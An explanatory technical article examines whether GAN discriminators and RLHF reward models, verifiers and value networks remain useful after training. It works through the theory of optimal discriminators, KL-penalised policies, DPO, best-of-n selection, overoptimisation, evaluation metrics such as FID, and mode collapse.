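# Whether learned discriminators and judges are still needed once the generator is trained

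## What a learned judge does during training

A generative model produces new examples of some kind of data, such as photographs or paragraphs of text. Many of these models, called generators, are trained with a judge, a second model that is also learned from data. The judge scores what the generator produces, and training changes the generator so that its scores go up. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a design used mostly for images, the judge is a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell real images from generated ones. When a language model is trained with reinforcement learning, the judge is usually a reward model, which gives a whole response a single score for quality.

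When training ends, developers normally keep the generator and drop the judge. The common view is that nothing is lost by doing so. Dunmore, Jang-Jaccard and colleagues (2023) write in their survey *Generative Adversarial Networks for Malware Detection* that the discriminator is "no longer required" once the generator's samples are good enough, because training the generator is "its singular purpose". That claim applies only when the generator is so good that the discriminator does no better than chance, and whether real generators reach that level is an empirical question.

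Some researchers think it is wasteful to discard the discriminator after training. Porres (2021), in *Discriminator Synthesis*, complained that a discriminator has to improve along with its generator, only for people to leave it unexplored or throw it out. Valvano, Leo and Tsaftaris (2021), in *Stop Throwing Away Discriminators! Re-using Adversaries for Test-Time Training*, used one to correct the mistakes of a program that outlines the heart in medical scans. But there is also a decent argument for discarding it, which *Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (2018) presents as a question: if the discriminator still holds useful information at the end, why did training not move that information into the generator? The answer depends on what passes between the two models during training.

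### The loop in a GAN

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method. The generator G turns a vector of random noise z into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes any image and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image came from the real data. One round of training goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of noise vectors, turn them into images with the generator, and draw a batch of real images of the same size.
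2. Score both batches with the discriminator.
3. Adjust the discriminator's weights to raise log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z))), averaged over the batch, where x is a real image. This pushes scores for real images towards 1 and scores for generated ones towards 0.
4. Draw fresh noise, generate and score again, and this time adjust only the generator. The gradient of the score runs backwards through the discriminator to the pixels of the generated image, and from the pixels into the generator's weights.

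The fourth step uses no real images. The generator learns about the data only through the discriminator, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the score.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave two losses for that step. In the first, the generator minimises log(1 − D(G(z))), which the discriminator tries to increase, so the two models play a minimax game over one function. Early in training, when the images are poor and the discriminator confidently rejects them, this loss yields hardly any gradient. In the second, their practical alternative, the generator minimises −log D(G(z)), which has the same fixed point but a much stronger early gradient.

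If the discriminator gives a generated image a 10% chance of being real, the second loss is −log 0.1, or 2.30 with natural logarithms. If the generator changes so that the score reaches 20%, the loss drops to 1.61, and at 50% it is 0.69. At a score of 10%, the gradient at the discriminator's raw output, before it becomes a probability, has size 0.9 under the second loss and 0.1 under the first. At 1% the sizes are 0.99 and 0.01, so under the first loss the worst images get the weakest correction. The discriminator's own loss on the 10% image is only 0.105, so the image does little to train the discriminator even though it can still improve the generator a lot.

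The generator and discriminator have to improve at a similar pace. Training the discriminator to completion every round would take too much computation and would overfit a finite dataset, so Goodfellow and colleagues allowed several discriminator steps for each generator step and used one in their experiments. A generator that trains for too long against a discriminator that isn't updated tends to turn many different noise vectors into the same image, a form of mode collapse. At each point in training, the discriminator is therefore fitted to detect the current generator's faults.

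In the ideal end state, the generator's images have no faults left and the discriminator outputs one half for everything it is shown. That output is ambiguous, because Valvano and colleagues point out that a discriminator giving it near the end of training may still reject a plainly unrealistic image, or may have lost the ability to recognise one. A third possibility is that it has memorised the real examples and rejects everything else. Only a discriminator that still recognises bad images is worth keeping, and to get one they had to mix deliberately corrupted examples into its training data until the end.

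### The loop in a language model

The standard method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written. About 40 contractors then ranked sets of four to nine of the model's responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred response.

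The reward model learns from these pairs. It is a language model whose output layer is replaced with one that produces a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and response y. Its loss on a pair is −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to between 0 and 1. If the winner's score is 2 points higher, the model in effect predicts an 88% chance that a labeller would prefer it, and the loss is 0.13. If the loser's score is 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13. InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted the preferences of labellers outside their training group about 70% of the time, while labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

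This loss depends only on the differences between scores. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adding the same amount to every reward therefore leaves the fit to the data unchanged. A score of 3.1 has no meaning by itself. A reward model can rank two answers well and still provide no threshold below which an answer is unacceptable, which matters a great deal if someone later wants to use it as a checker.

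Next comes the policy, which is the reinforcement-learning name for the generator. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes responses with better-than-expected scores more probable. The quantity to maximise also contains a penalty:

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability of the response under the policy, and π_ref(y|x) is its probability under the reference policy, normally the model before reinforcement learning. The average of the log ratio over the policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution is from the reference policy's. With β at 0.05, a response that has become 100 times as probable as under the reference policy loses 0.05 × ln 100, or about 0.23 points of reward.

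*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier application of the recipe, gives two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason implies that the reward model is reliable only on responses similar to its training data. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a large reward model made it possible to lower β from 0.05 to 0.0325, which is consistent with earlier evidence that better judges are harder to exploit.

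The reward arrives only on the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word), as *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes, so a 300-token response gets one number that doesn't show which tokens earned it. PPO therefore trains a second judge, the value network or critic, which reads a partial response and predicts the reward that the finished response will get from the current policy. For example, if the predicted reward is 0.4 after "The capital of Australia is" and −0.6 after the policy adds "Sydney", PPO attributes the drop of 1.0 to "Sydney". Training reduces the squared error between the value network's predictions and the rewards that actually arrive. Ouyang and colleagues started the value network from a copy of the reward model.

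Work on reasoning uses two more kinds of judge. A verifier estimates whether an answer or proof is correct, rather than whether people like it. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, while an ordinary "outcome" model scores only the end. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, place the PRM between a single final score and a score on every token. A PRM is easy to confuse with a value network because both score unfinished work. But a PRM typically rates the step just taken, while a value network predicts the result of the whole attempt, which depends on which policy finishes it. A sound first step can therefore deserve a high PRM score but a low value if a weak policy has to complete the solution.

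Some training runs have no learned judge to keep. When a program can check the final answer against a known one, developers often use the result of that check as the reward. The popular algorithm GRPO also needs no value network, because it samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response's score with the group's average.

### Where the two loops differ

A discriminator trains against its generator throughout, whereas a reward model is usually trained once and then frozen while the policy keeps changing. Pan and colleagues describe how the policy then produces text less and less like the reward model's training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* measured the effect directly. The experimenters trained a series of policies against one fixed reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties, and asked people to compare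 the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation helped, but with more of it, people's preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human judgement. This effect is called overoptimisation, and it means that after a long run, a frozen judge may be least reliable on the outputs the finished policy produces.

Keeping the reward model fixed while the policy trains is more a custom than a necessity. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the cycle, collecting new comparisons on the current best policy and training a new reward model on them, though most of their own comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between updating the policy and updating the reward model. The value network has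 to be updated throughout training because it predicts how the current policy will perform.

The judges also provide training signals in different forms. A GAN generator receives a gradient for every pixel. Text consists of discrete tokens, so in the usual set-up no gradient can run from the score back through the words, and the policy receives only a number for each response it tries. It gets no information about how the reward model would score other responses.

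A discriminator estimates whether an image came from the data or from this particular generator, so the differences it detects shrink as the generator improves. A reward model estimates which of two responses a person would prefer, a question that still has an answer when both responses are excellent.

### Ways of using a judge, and of scoring the result

The simplest use of a judge after training is best-of-n, which draws n outputs from the generator and returns the one the judge scores highest. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, eight independent draws contain at least one correct solution 94% of the time. Best-of-n returns a correct solution only if the judge scores it highest, and it requires generating and scoring all eight outputs. The gain therefore depends on both how much the generator's outputs vary and how accurately the judge scores them, and a larger n creates more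 chances for a wrong output to get the highest score.

Majority voting also draws n answers, but it returns the most frequent one and needs no judge. It works when answers are short enough to match exactly, but the most frequent answer can be wrong. If the correct answer comes up 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, more draws make the vote more likely to return that wrong answer, while a good verifier could still pick out the correct one.

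Most comparisons of image generators use two automatic scores, both of which depend on Inception, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The Inception Score (IS) is high when the classifier gives each generated image a confident label and the labels vary across the set. It is the exponential of the average KL divergence between p(y|x), the label probabilities for one image, and p(y), their average over all images. IS doesn't compare generated images with real ones, and it ignores variety within a class, as the review *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) points out. With ten classes, a generator that produces only one perfect image per class still gets the maximum score of 10.

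The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) does use real images. It takes the classifier's internal features for a real and a generated set, computes the mean m and covariance matrix C of each, and reports

‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal and lower is better. FID can detect missing variety within a class. It sees nothing beyond means and covariances, though. *FLD+* (2024) gives the example of a single round Gaussian cloud and a mixture of four Gaussians with the same overall mean and covariance: two different distributions at a distance of 0. FID also comes out too high on small samples, so the usual advice is to use more than 50,000 images. And both scores reward a model that has merely memorised a small sample of real data, according to *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021).

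These scores agree with human judgment less reliably than their popularity suggests. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) compared FID with how often people mistook generated images for real ones and found no correlation. Replacing Inception with a newer image encoder restored the correlation. FID is still the most popular measure, according to *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026). A small improvement in FID from keeping a discriminator is therefore weak evidence that anyone would see the difference. Both scores also describe sets of images, so neither can be used to check whether a judge is right about a single image.

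### Three needs after training

Asking whether a judge is "still needed" runs together three jobs:

- **Better outputs.** The generator stays as it is, and the judge chooses among its samples or helps to correct them at the time of use.
- **Further training.** The generator has to improve again or adapt to new conditions, and something must supply the signal.
- **Checking.** Someone wants to know whether a given output is acceptable, even if no better one is on offer.

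One judge can do well at one of these and badly at another. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters that estimates whether a model's response to a mathematics problem is correct, given a reference answer. It was right 89.42% of the time on a benchmark of such decisions, ahead of rival verifiers up to six times its size. But when they froze the verifier and used it as the reward for training a small Llama model, the model's average over five mathematics tests fell from 38.50 to 24.80. The average rose to 42.69 when they instead updated the verifier at every training step.

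The verifier's benchmark accuracy stayed near 89.7% throughout those updates, so the frozen version that ruined the policy and the updated version that improved it scored about the same. Presumably the benchmark contained few of the odd responses that a policy learns to produce when it trains against one fixed judge. Hong and colleagues conclude that the problem is frozen reward models themselves, not the settings. That goes further than their experiment, which used a single, very light penalty coefficient (0.001) on two small models. A plain answer-matching rule, with no learned judge, brought the same Llama model to 42.19, half a point below the best result.

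A judge that is good at choosing outputs can still be a poor one to train with, depending partly on which generator it trains. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models on its own benchmark and then used each for best-of-16 sampling. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.87. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, however, some of the top scorers barely improved the policy. The judges that failed had started from a different fine-tuned model than the policy (a Llama Instruct model, say, where the policy was a Tulu model built on the same Llama base), or had trained on prompts unlike those in the PPO runs.

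Each reason for keeping a judge needs its own experiment. To test whether the judge improves outputs, the experiment must compare a generator's plain samples with samples the judge picks from the same generator, using equal compute. For short answers, the judge has to beat majority voting, which uses the same n samples without a judge. Quality must be measured independently of the judge, because choosing the sample it scores highest raises its score whether or not the outputs are better. For images, the comparison should also measure variety, because a filter that discards everything unusual can make the remaining images look better.

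To test whether further training still needs the old judge, an experiment would start from one finished generator and continue training it in four ways: with the old judge frozen, with the old judge updated, with a new judge trained from scratch, and with no learned judge. Hong and colleagues ran three of these arms, though they started from an ordinary instruction-tuned model and not from one that the verifier had already trained. They did not include the arm with a new judge, so their results can't show whether the old judge's weights are worth storing or only the data used to train it.

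Testing a learned judge requires outputs from the finished generator, trustworthy labels, a count of both missed errors and false alarms, and a comparison with other checkers a developer could use. Hong and colleagues compared their purpose-built verifier with Qwen3-4B, a larger, general-purpose language model that they prompted to grade the responses. On the same benchmark, Qwen3-4B was right 94.17% of the time and the verifier 89.42%. Both had the reference answer, which a user with a new problem does not have. Ordinary reward models, without the reference answer, scored between 47% and 53% on a test where guessing would give about 50%.

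## Theory: what is left for the judge to say when training succeeds

In the ideal case, a discriminator ends training by giving every image the same score, so it is useless for choosing between them. A reward model, by contrast, still ranks responses, and the policy trained against it still produces some of the low-ranked ones. Both results follow from short derivations, but they rest on assumptions that real training runs don't meet, and the conclusions change when those assumptions fail.

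### The best possible discriminator

Goodfellow and colleagues worked out the best scores a discriminator could give against a fixed generator. Let p_data(x) be the probability of image x in the real data and p_gen(x) its probability under the generator (strictly, both are densities, since images vary continuously). The discriminator maximises an average over real and generated images, and the part of that average that involves x is

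p_data(x) log D(x) + p_gen(x) log(1 − D(x))

Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives p_data(x)/D(x) = p_gen(x)/(1 − D(x)), which rearranges to

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

D*(x) is the probability that x is real if x came from an even mix of real and generated images. It also gives the density ratio, because D*(x)/(1 − D*(x)) = p_data(x)/p_gen(x).

Suppose the data consists of two outcomes, A and B, with probability 0.5 each, and the generator produces A 80% of the time and B 20%. The best discriminator gives A a score of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.8), or 0.385, and B a score of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or 0.714. The density ratios are 0.625 for A and 2.5 for B, so B is two and a half times as common in the data as in the generator's output. Rejection sampling would restore the even split by keeping every B and a quarter of the As.

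If the generator improves to 60/40, the scores move to 0.455 and 0.556. At 50/50, both are 0.5. The same holds for any number of outcomes, because wherever p_gen(x) equals p_data(x), the formula reduces to p/(p + p), or one half.

Goodfellow and colleagues also showed that the generator does best only when it matches the data. Putting D* back into the objective gives

−log 4 + 2 JSD(p_data, p_gen)

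where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. It is zero only when the distributions are identical. In the example, the objective is −1.285 for the 80/20 generator and falls to its minimum of −log 4, or −1.386, at 50/50. Under ideal conditions, then, the question that *Discriminator Rejection Sampling* raised has a simple answer. Training does move everything the discriminator has learned into the generator, and there is nothing left to keep.

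That transfer works only while the discriminator keeps changing. If its scores were fixed at 0.385 for A and 0.714 for B, the generator would minimize its loss by producing only B. The best discriminator against that generator would score A at 1 and B at 0.333, reversing the order. A discriminator's scores show how to correct one particular generator, so they go out of date as soon as that generator is updated to use them.

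### What the ideal result assumes

The proof that training reaches this end state assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum after every generator update. It also assumes that training can adjust the generator's distribution directly, one outcome at a time. The objective is convex in that distribution, so small enough steps lead to the single best point. Real training adjusts a network's weights instead, and the same guarantee doesn't hold there. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged this and relied on the good practical record of neural networks.

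Another assumption is unlimited data. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) points out that nobody knows the two densities in practice, so the discriminator has to learn from a finite set of examples. A generated image almost never equals a training image, so a discriminator with unlimited capacity can score every training image at 1 and everything else at 0, even when the generator is perfect.

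Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) showed in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a Gaussian distribution and a finite sample from it is log 2, the largest possible value, however many examples the sample contains. A generator could bring the output of a discriminator with unlimited capacity to one half only by reproducing the training set, and it would then have learned nothing beyond the examples.

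The formula also needs the two distributions to overlap. D* is 1 for an image that only the data contains and 0 for an image that only the generator makes. If none of the generator's images could have come from the data, they all score 0, and the discriminator cannot rank them. For an image that neither source would produce, the formula gives 0/0, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that the discriminator need not be defined there. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use the discriminator as a checker, since a corrupted scan or an unrelated photograph may well come from neither source. It helps explain why Valvano and colleagues had to add corrupted examples to their discriminator's training data.

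### Discriminators of limited size

Real discriminators have a fixed number of parameters. Arora and colleagues proved that a generator can fool such a discriminator while covering only a small part of the data.

A generator could store m real images and output one of them at random. Any one discriminator would give the stored images about the same average score as real images in general, because the stored images are a random sample. With 10,000 of them and scores between 0 and 1, the typical gap is at most 0.005. Fooling every discriminator of a given size at once takes more images, but the number needed is limited because a network with p parameters can represent only so many meaningfully different functions. Arora and colleagues showed that, up to constants and logarithms, p/ε² stored images are very likely to keep the gap below ε for all discriminators with p parameters. Giving the discriminator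 more real images doesn't help, because its size limits what it can detect.

For a discriminator with a million parameters and ε of 0.1, the theorem's p/ε² is 100 million images, while CelebA, a standard set of celebrity faces for training GANs, contains about 200,000. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a discriminator would overlook a generator that produces only ten faces. It matters because real data may be far more varied than any set of 100 million images. Arora and colleagues point out that the number of separate peaks, or modes, in a distribution can grow exponentially with its number of dimensions, and 100 million would then be a tiny fraction of them.

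Arora and colleagues also proved that the game has an approximate equilibrium in which the discriminator outputs one half everywhere and neither side can gain more than ε by changing alone. The generator in that proof is a mixture of roughly p/ε² smaller generators, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Combining the mixture into a single network takes on the order of p² parameters. The proof makes no assumption about the data, so the discriminator can output one half everywhere even if the generator hasn't learned the true distribution. They left open whether ordinary training finds such an equilibrium.

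They add that if the human visual system also behaves like a network of moderate size, images that the discriminator cannot distinguish from real ones may look realistic to people even though much of the variety is missing. This is speculative, but it suggests that a score of one half is better evidence of realism than of variety.

An exponentially large discriminator would solve this problem, but Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* that any discriminator of practical size may still fail. Their argument borrows from cryptography, where a pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can tell from a truly random string. Stretching 100 random bits to 200 produces at most 2^100 of the 2^200 possible strings, so nearly all of them are missing, yet no efficient test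 can detect this.

Chen and colleagues assumed that pseudorandom generators of a certain simple kind exist, as most cryptographers believe, and used them to design small image-style generators. Their output is far from the target distribution, yet every discriminator of polynomial size and smoothness gives the two nearly the same average score. An ordinary discriminator network trained to separate such output from uniform noise also failed. However, Chen and colleagues designed these generators by hand, so the result doesn't show that GAN training would ever produce one.

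There are also positive results. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) argues that the right class of discriminators forces a generator to be diverse. Chen and colleagues place it among several works that derive guarantees of this type, but object that these guarantees either weaken badly as the number of dimensions grows or need strong assumptions, such as that the generator's computation can be run in reverse.

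### Games with no equilibrium

When a generator can match the data exactly, the matched generator and a constant discriminator form a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can gain by changing alone. A constant discriminator gives every generator the same score, so the generator can't gain by changing, and the discriminator would not help train it further.

In *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) studied generators that can't match the data. They argue that this is the normal case, because common techniques for stabilising GANs restrict what the generator can produce. Their main theorem uses a simple game in which the data follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation above 1. The generator multiplies standard normal noise by a factor of at most 1 and adds a constant, so its output can never be as spread out as the data.

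Suppose the data has a standard deviation of 2, and the generator's closest match is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best discriminator against that generator gives a score of 0.33 at x = 0 and 0.94 at x = 3, because values far from zero are much more common in the data than in the generator's output. The generator can therefore raise its scores by shifting all its output towards 3. The discriminator then improves by lowering its scores on that side, after which the generator can gain by moving again. Farnia and Ozdaglar proved that this game has no equilibrium under the original GAN loss. They proved the same for two versions of the Wasserstein GAN, a variant whose discriminator outputs an unbounded score instead of a probability, but one of those proofs covers only the one-dimensional case.

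Under the opposite restriction, both Wasserstein games do have an equilibrium. Here the data's standard deviation is below 1 and the generator must multiply its noise by at least 1, so its output is always too spread out. In one dimension, the discriminator in the standard Wasserstein game can score each value as −|x|, which gives higher scores to values near zero. The generator can't improve its score because it can't make its output any narrower. At this equilibrium, the discriminator still contains information that training can't transfer to the generator but that somebody could use to choose among finished samples.

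Farnia and Ozdaglar also tested whether real GANs end at an equilibrium. They trained three kinds of GAN on handwritten digits and on CelebA faces for 200,000 generator steps, froze each discriminator, and then trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. The generator's loss could not have fallen at an equilibrium, but it fell quickly in all six runs, and the images lost their quality completely. The trained discriminators still gave the generator a way to lower its loss, but training against a frozen discriminator ruined the generator. Similarly, the frozen discriminator in the two-outcome example would lead to a generator that produces only B.

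In a second set of runs, Farnia and Ozdaglar let the discriminator readjust slightly, starting from its final state, before each generator step. The loss and the images then barely changed. They call this kind of stable point a proximal equilibrium. An old discriminator may therefore be a sensible starting point for further training, as long as it continues to learn.

### What a constant score proves

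Suppose a trained discriminator outputs about 0.5 for every image, real or generated. If it were the best possible discriminator, this would mean the generator had matched the data, but an ordinary network's score shows only that this network, trained in this way, did not separate real images from generated ones. The generator may have memorised the training set or missed most of the data's variety, or the discriminator may have stopped working.

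A discriminator that finds a difference is much stronger evidence than one that finds none. If even a small discriminator separates fresh real images from generated ones better than chance, the two distributions differ. The images have to be fresh to rule out memorisation.

A generator that matches the data perfectly can still produce poor images. If 5% of the photographs in the data are blurred, 5% of a perfect generator's images will be blurred too, and the best discriminator will score them 0.5, like all the others. The density ratio measures only whether an image is more or less common in the generator's output than in the data. Rejecting blurred images requires a judge trained to do that.

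### Why a discriminator has to go flat

Learning from a judge doesn't have to end in a constant score. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (Dai, Almahairi and colleagues, 2017) traces the constant score to the fact that a GAN generator learns only from the discriminator. If the generator matched the data but the discriminator still scored some realistic images above others, the generator would shift towards the higher-scoring images and stop matching the data. It can keep matching the data only if all the scores are equal.

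Dai and colleagues therefore added a second signal, which rewards the generator for high entropy, meaning varied output. Their discriminator assigns each image a number called its energy, and the generator is also trained to keep the average energy of its images low. At the optimum the generator still matches the data, but the energy of an image is now −log p_data(x) plus a constant, so the discriminator retains information about how common each image is.

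If the data is 80% A and 20% B, the costs (leaving out the constant) are 0.22 for A and 1.61 for B. The generator still produces B 20% of the time, despite its higher cost, because producing only A would lose too much entropy. Like the original GAN result, this derivation assumes unlimited capacity. The entropy of a generator network is also hard to compute, so Dai and colleagues had to approximate it. The entropy term works only with their cost-based objective, since adding it to the original GAN loss doesn't give both a matching generator and an informative discriminator.

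The standard training objective for language models already contains a second signal of this sort, the KL penalty.

### The best policy under a reward model

The policy π has to maximise the average penalised reward of its own responses, which for a single prompt is the average of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Liu and colleagues still give this as the usual objective in 2026. Its exact solution was known before language models used it, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made it the basis of a new training method. The solution is

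π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, take the logarithm of both sides and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) turns the objective into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy does not affect the first term. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* gives the highest possible value.

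Training multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. A large β keeps the policy near the reference, and as β shrinks towards zero, the policy puts nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring response.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and β is 1. Multiplying these probabilities by exp(0), exp(1) and exp(2) gives 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478, which add up to a Z of 2.793. Dividing by Z gives the trained policy in the table. The last two rows show what happens when the reward model also picks the best of four samples.

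| | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Trained policy | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 |
| Best-of-4 from the reference policy | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 1.53 |
| Best-of-4 from the trained policy | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.95 |

Training has succeeded here, since no policy scores higher on the penalised objective, yet a single sample is still the worst response 18% of the time. With four samples, the chance that at least one is the best response is 1 − 0.47⁴, or 95%, and the reward model then selects it. This raises the mean reward from 1.35 to 1.95.

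### Recovering the reward from the policy

The formula for r(y) in that derivation also shows that the trained policy contains the reward model's ranking. In the example, the logarithms of π*/π_ref for the three responses are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. These are 1 apart, like the original rewards, and adding log Z, which is 1.03, gives the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

Rafailov and colleagues used this identity to train a policy without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), takes the usual loss for training a reward model on pairs of responses and replaces each reward with β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Z is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels. The loss becomes

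−log σ(β log(π(winner)/π_ref(winner)) − β log(π(loser)/π_ref(loser)))

and minimising it raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL penalty hasn't disappeared, because the reference policy is still in the formula. Anyone who later wants to score responses this way therefore has to keep the reference policy as well as the trained one. Discarding the reward model may not save any storage.

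The recovered scores are missing the term containing Z, which depends on the prompt and is impractical to compute for text because it sums over every possible response. If the three rewards in the example were −5, −4 and −3, the trained policy would be the same, so you can't tell from its probabilities whether all the available responses are bad. Rafailov and colleagues proved that nothing else is lost. Any reward function that fits the standard preference model differs from some log ratio of two policies only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone. Preference data doesn't determine that amount for a separate reward model either.

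The recovery is exact only if training reaches the optimum. If training stopped early, at probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the log ratios would be −0.51, 0 and 0.69. The order would still be correct, but the gaps would shrink from 1 and 1 to 0.51 and 0.69. A real policy is a finite network trained on a small share of all possible prompts, and the theory does not guarantee that even the order will be correct on the rest.

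A response's probability is also a poor substitute for its reward. Suppose the reference policy had given the three responses, from worst to best, probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. The trained policy's probabilities would then be about 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06, so the worst response would still be by far the most likely, and majority voting would usually return it. The ratio of each response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy would still rank the responses correctly, because training multiplied the best one's probability by about six and reduced the worst one's.

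### Why selection still helps a fully trained policy

Selection raises the reward in the example because the penalty is designed to stop training short of the highest reward. A developer could get the same gain without keeping the judge by training with β at 0.29 instead of 1, which would give a policy with a mean reward of 1.95 from single samples.

Under the original objective, that gain isn't an improvement. Best-of-4 from the trained policy has a KL divergence of 1.39 from the reference policy, which leaves a penalised value of 0.56, compared with 1.03 for the trained policy alone. Whether selection helps therefore depends on why the penalty was there. If it was meant to preserve variety in the policy as a whole, selecting for one user who wants one good answer does little harm. If it was meant to keep the policy away from responses that the reward model scores wrongly, selection brings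 back the risk of producing them.

The identity behind DPO also allows a third option, discarding the reward model and selecting responses by the log ratio of the two policies. In the ideal case, this ratio ranks responses in the same order as the reward model, so best-of-4 again gives 1.95. The theory therefore supports keeping some way to compare finished responses, but it doesn't show that the original judge is needed to compare them.

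Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with best-of-n. On summarisation, DPO's highest win rate against human-written summaries exceeded that of best-of-n, and on dialogue DPO did about as well as the best of 128 samples. But they drew those samples from models that had not yet been through preference training. The comparison corresponds to the second and third rows of the table, and it does not show how much a judge would add to the trained policy.

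A perfectly trained GAN offers no such gain. Its discriminator gives all four samples a score of one half, so picking the highest is the same as picking at random. Selecting with a different judge would change the mix of images, but the generator already matches the data, so any change would make the match worse. GAN theory therefore predicts that keeping the discriminator helps only where training fell short of its goal. The theory of reward models predicts that selection raises the score even after perfect training, because the training objective balances reward against staying close to the reference policy.

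These calculations all treat the reward model's score as the true value of a response. If the third response in the example were really worth 0 instead of 2, the trained policy's true mean would be 0.29, and best-of-4 would cut it to 0.05, because selection can overoptimise the score just as training can.

Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, dropped the assumption of a good reward model and asked when a judge learned from data can improve a fixed policy by selecting among its responses. In their setting, a response is either good or bad, and the policy has at least a γ chance of producing a good one for any prompt. Drawing (1/γ) log(1/ε) responses is enough to include a good one with probability 1 − ε. For example, if γ is 0.2, 15 draws give a 95% chance.

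The judge then has to find the good response. Hanneke and colleagues train a model to compare two responses at a time and run a tournament among the responses. They prove that learning to select in this way is possible exactly when what they call the alignment dimension is finite. This dimension is the largest number of response pairs for which the candidate reward functions allow every possible combination of winners. If it is infinite, a learner may be unable to infer from the labels on some pairs which response is good in the others.

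Their guarantee requires the training examples to come from the same policy that later supplies the candidates. A reward model kept after reinforcement learning often does not meet this condition, because it was trained on an earlier policy's responses. In the three-response example, training made the top response 2.65 times as probable as before, so the judge's average squared error can be up to 2.65 times as large on the trained policy's responses as on the reference policy's. For long texts, whose probabilities can change by much larger factors, accuracy on the old policy's responses guarantees very little about accuracy on the new policy's.

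## Observed training runs: mode collapse and instability

GAN training usually ends when the computing budget runs out, or when the images get worse and the developers return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the models), rather than at the equilibrium described in theory. The discriminator in that checkpoint may still detect real faults in the generator, or it may be partway through an oscillation that would soon have reversed its scores. Which is more likely depends on how the run went wrong.

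### How GAN training goes wrong

A generator learns only from the gradient at images it already produces, which is one cause of mode collapse. Suppose the data contains cats and dogs, but the generator makes only dogs. The discriminator may give cats very high scores, but small changes to a picture of a dog lead to a slightly better dog. Getting from a dog to a cat means passing through pictures of neither, which score badly. Training therefore can't pass the discriminator's information about cats on to the generator. Using the discriminator to select among finished samples doesn't help either, because this generator never produces a cat.

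Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, attribute mode collapse to the loss function. The original loss requires only that generated images end up on the "real" side of the discriminator's decision boundary. When one boundary separates all the real images from all the generated ones, the generator can satisfy the loss by moving every image just past it, even if they all land in one small region. The paper uses a "relativistic" loss from earlier work, which pairs each generated image with a real one and depends on the difference between the discriminator's scores for the two. This in effect keeps a boundary near every real image, so the generator can't satisfy the loss by crossing in just one place.

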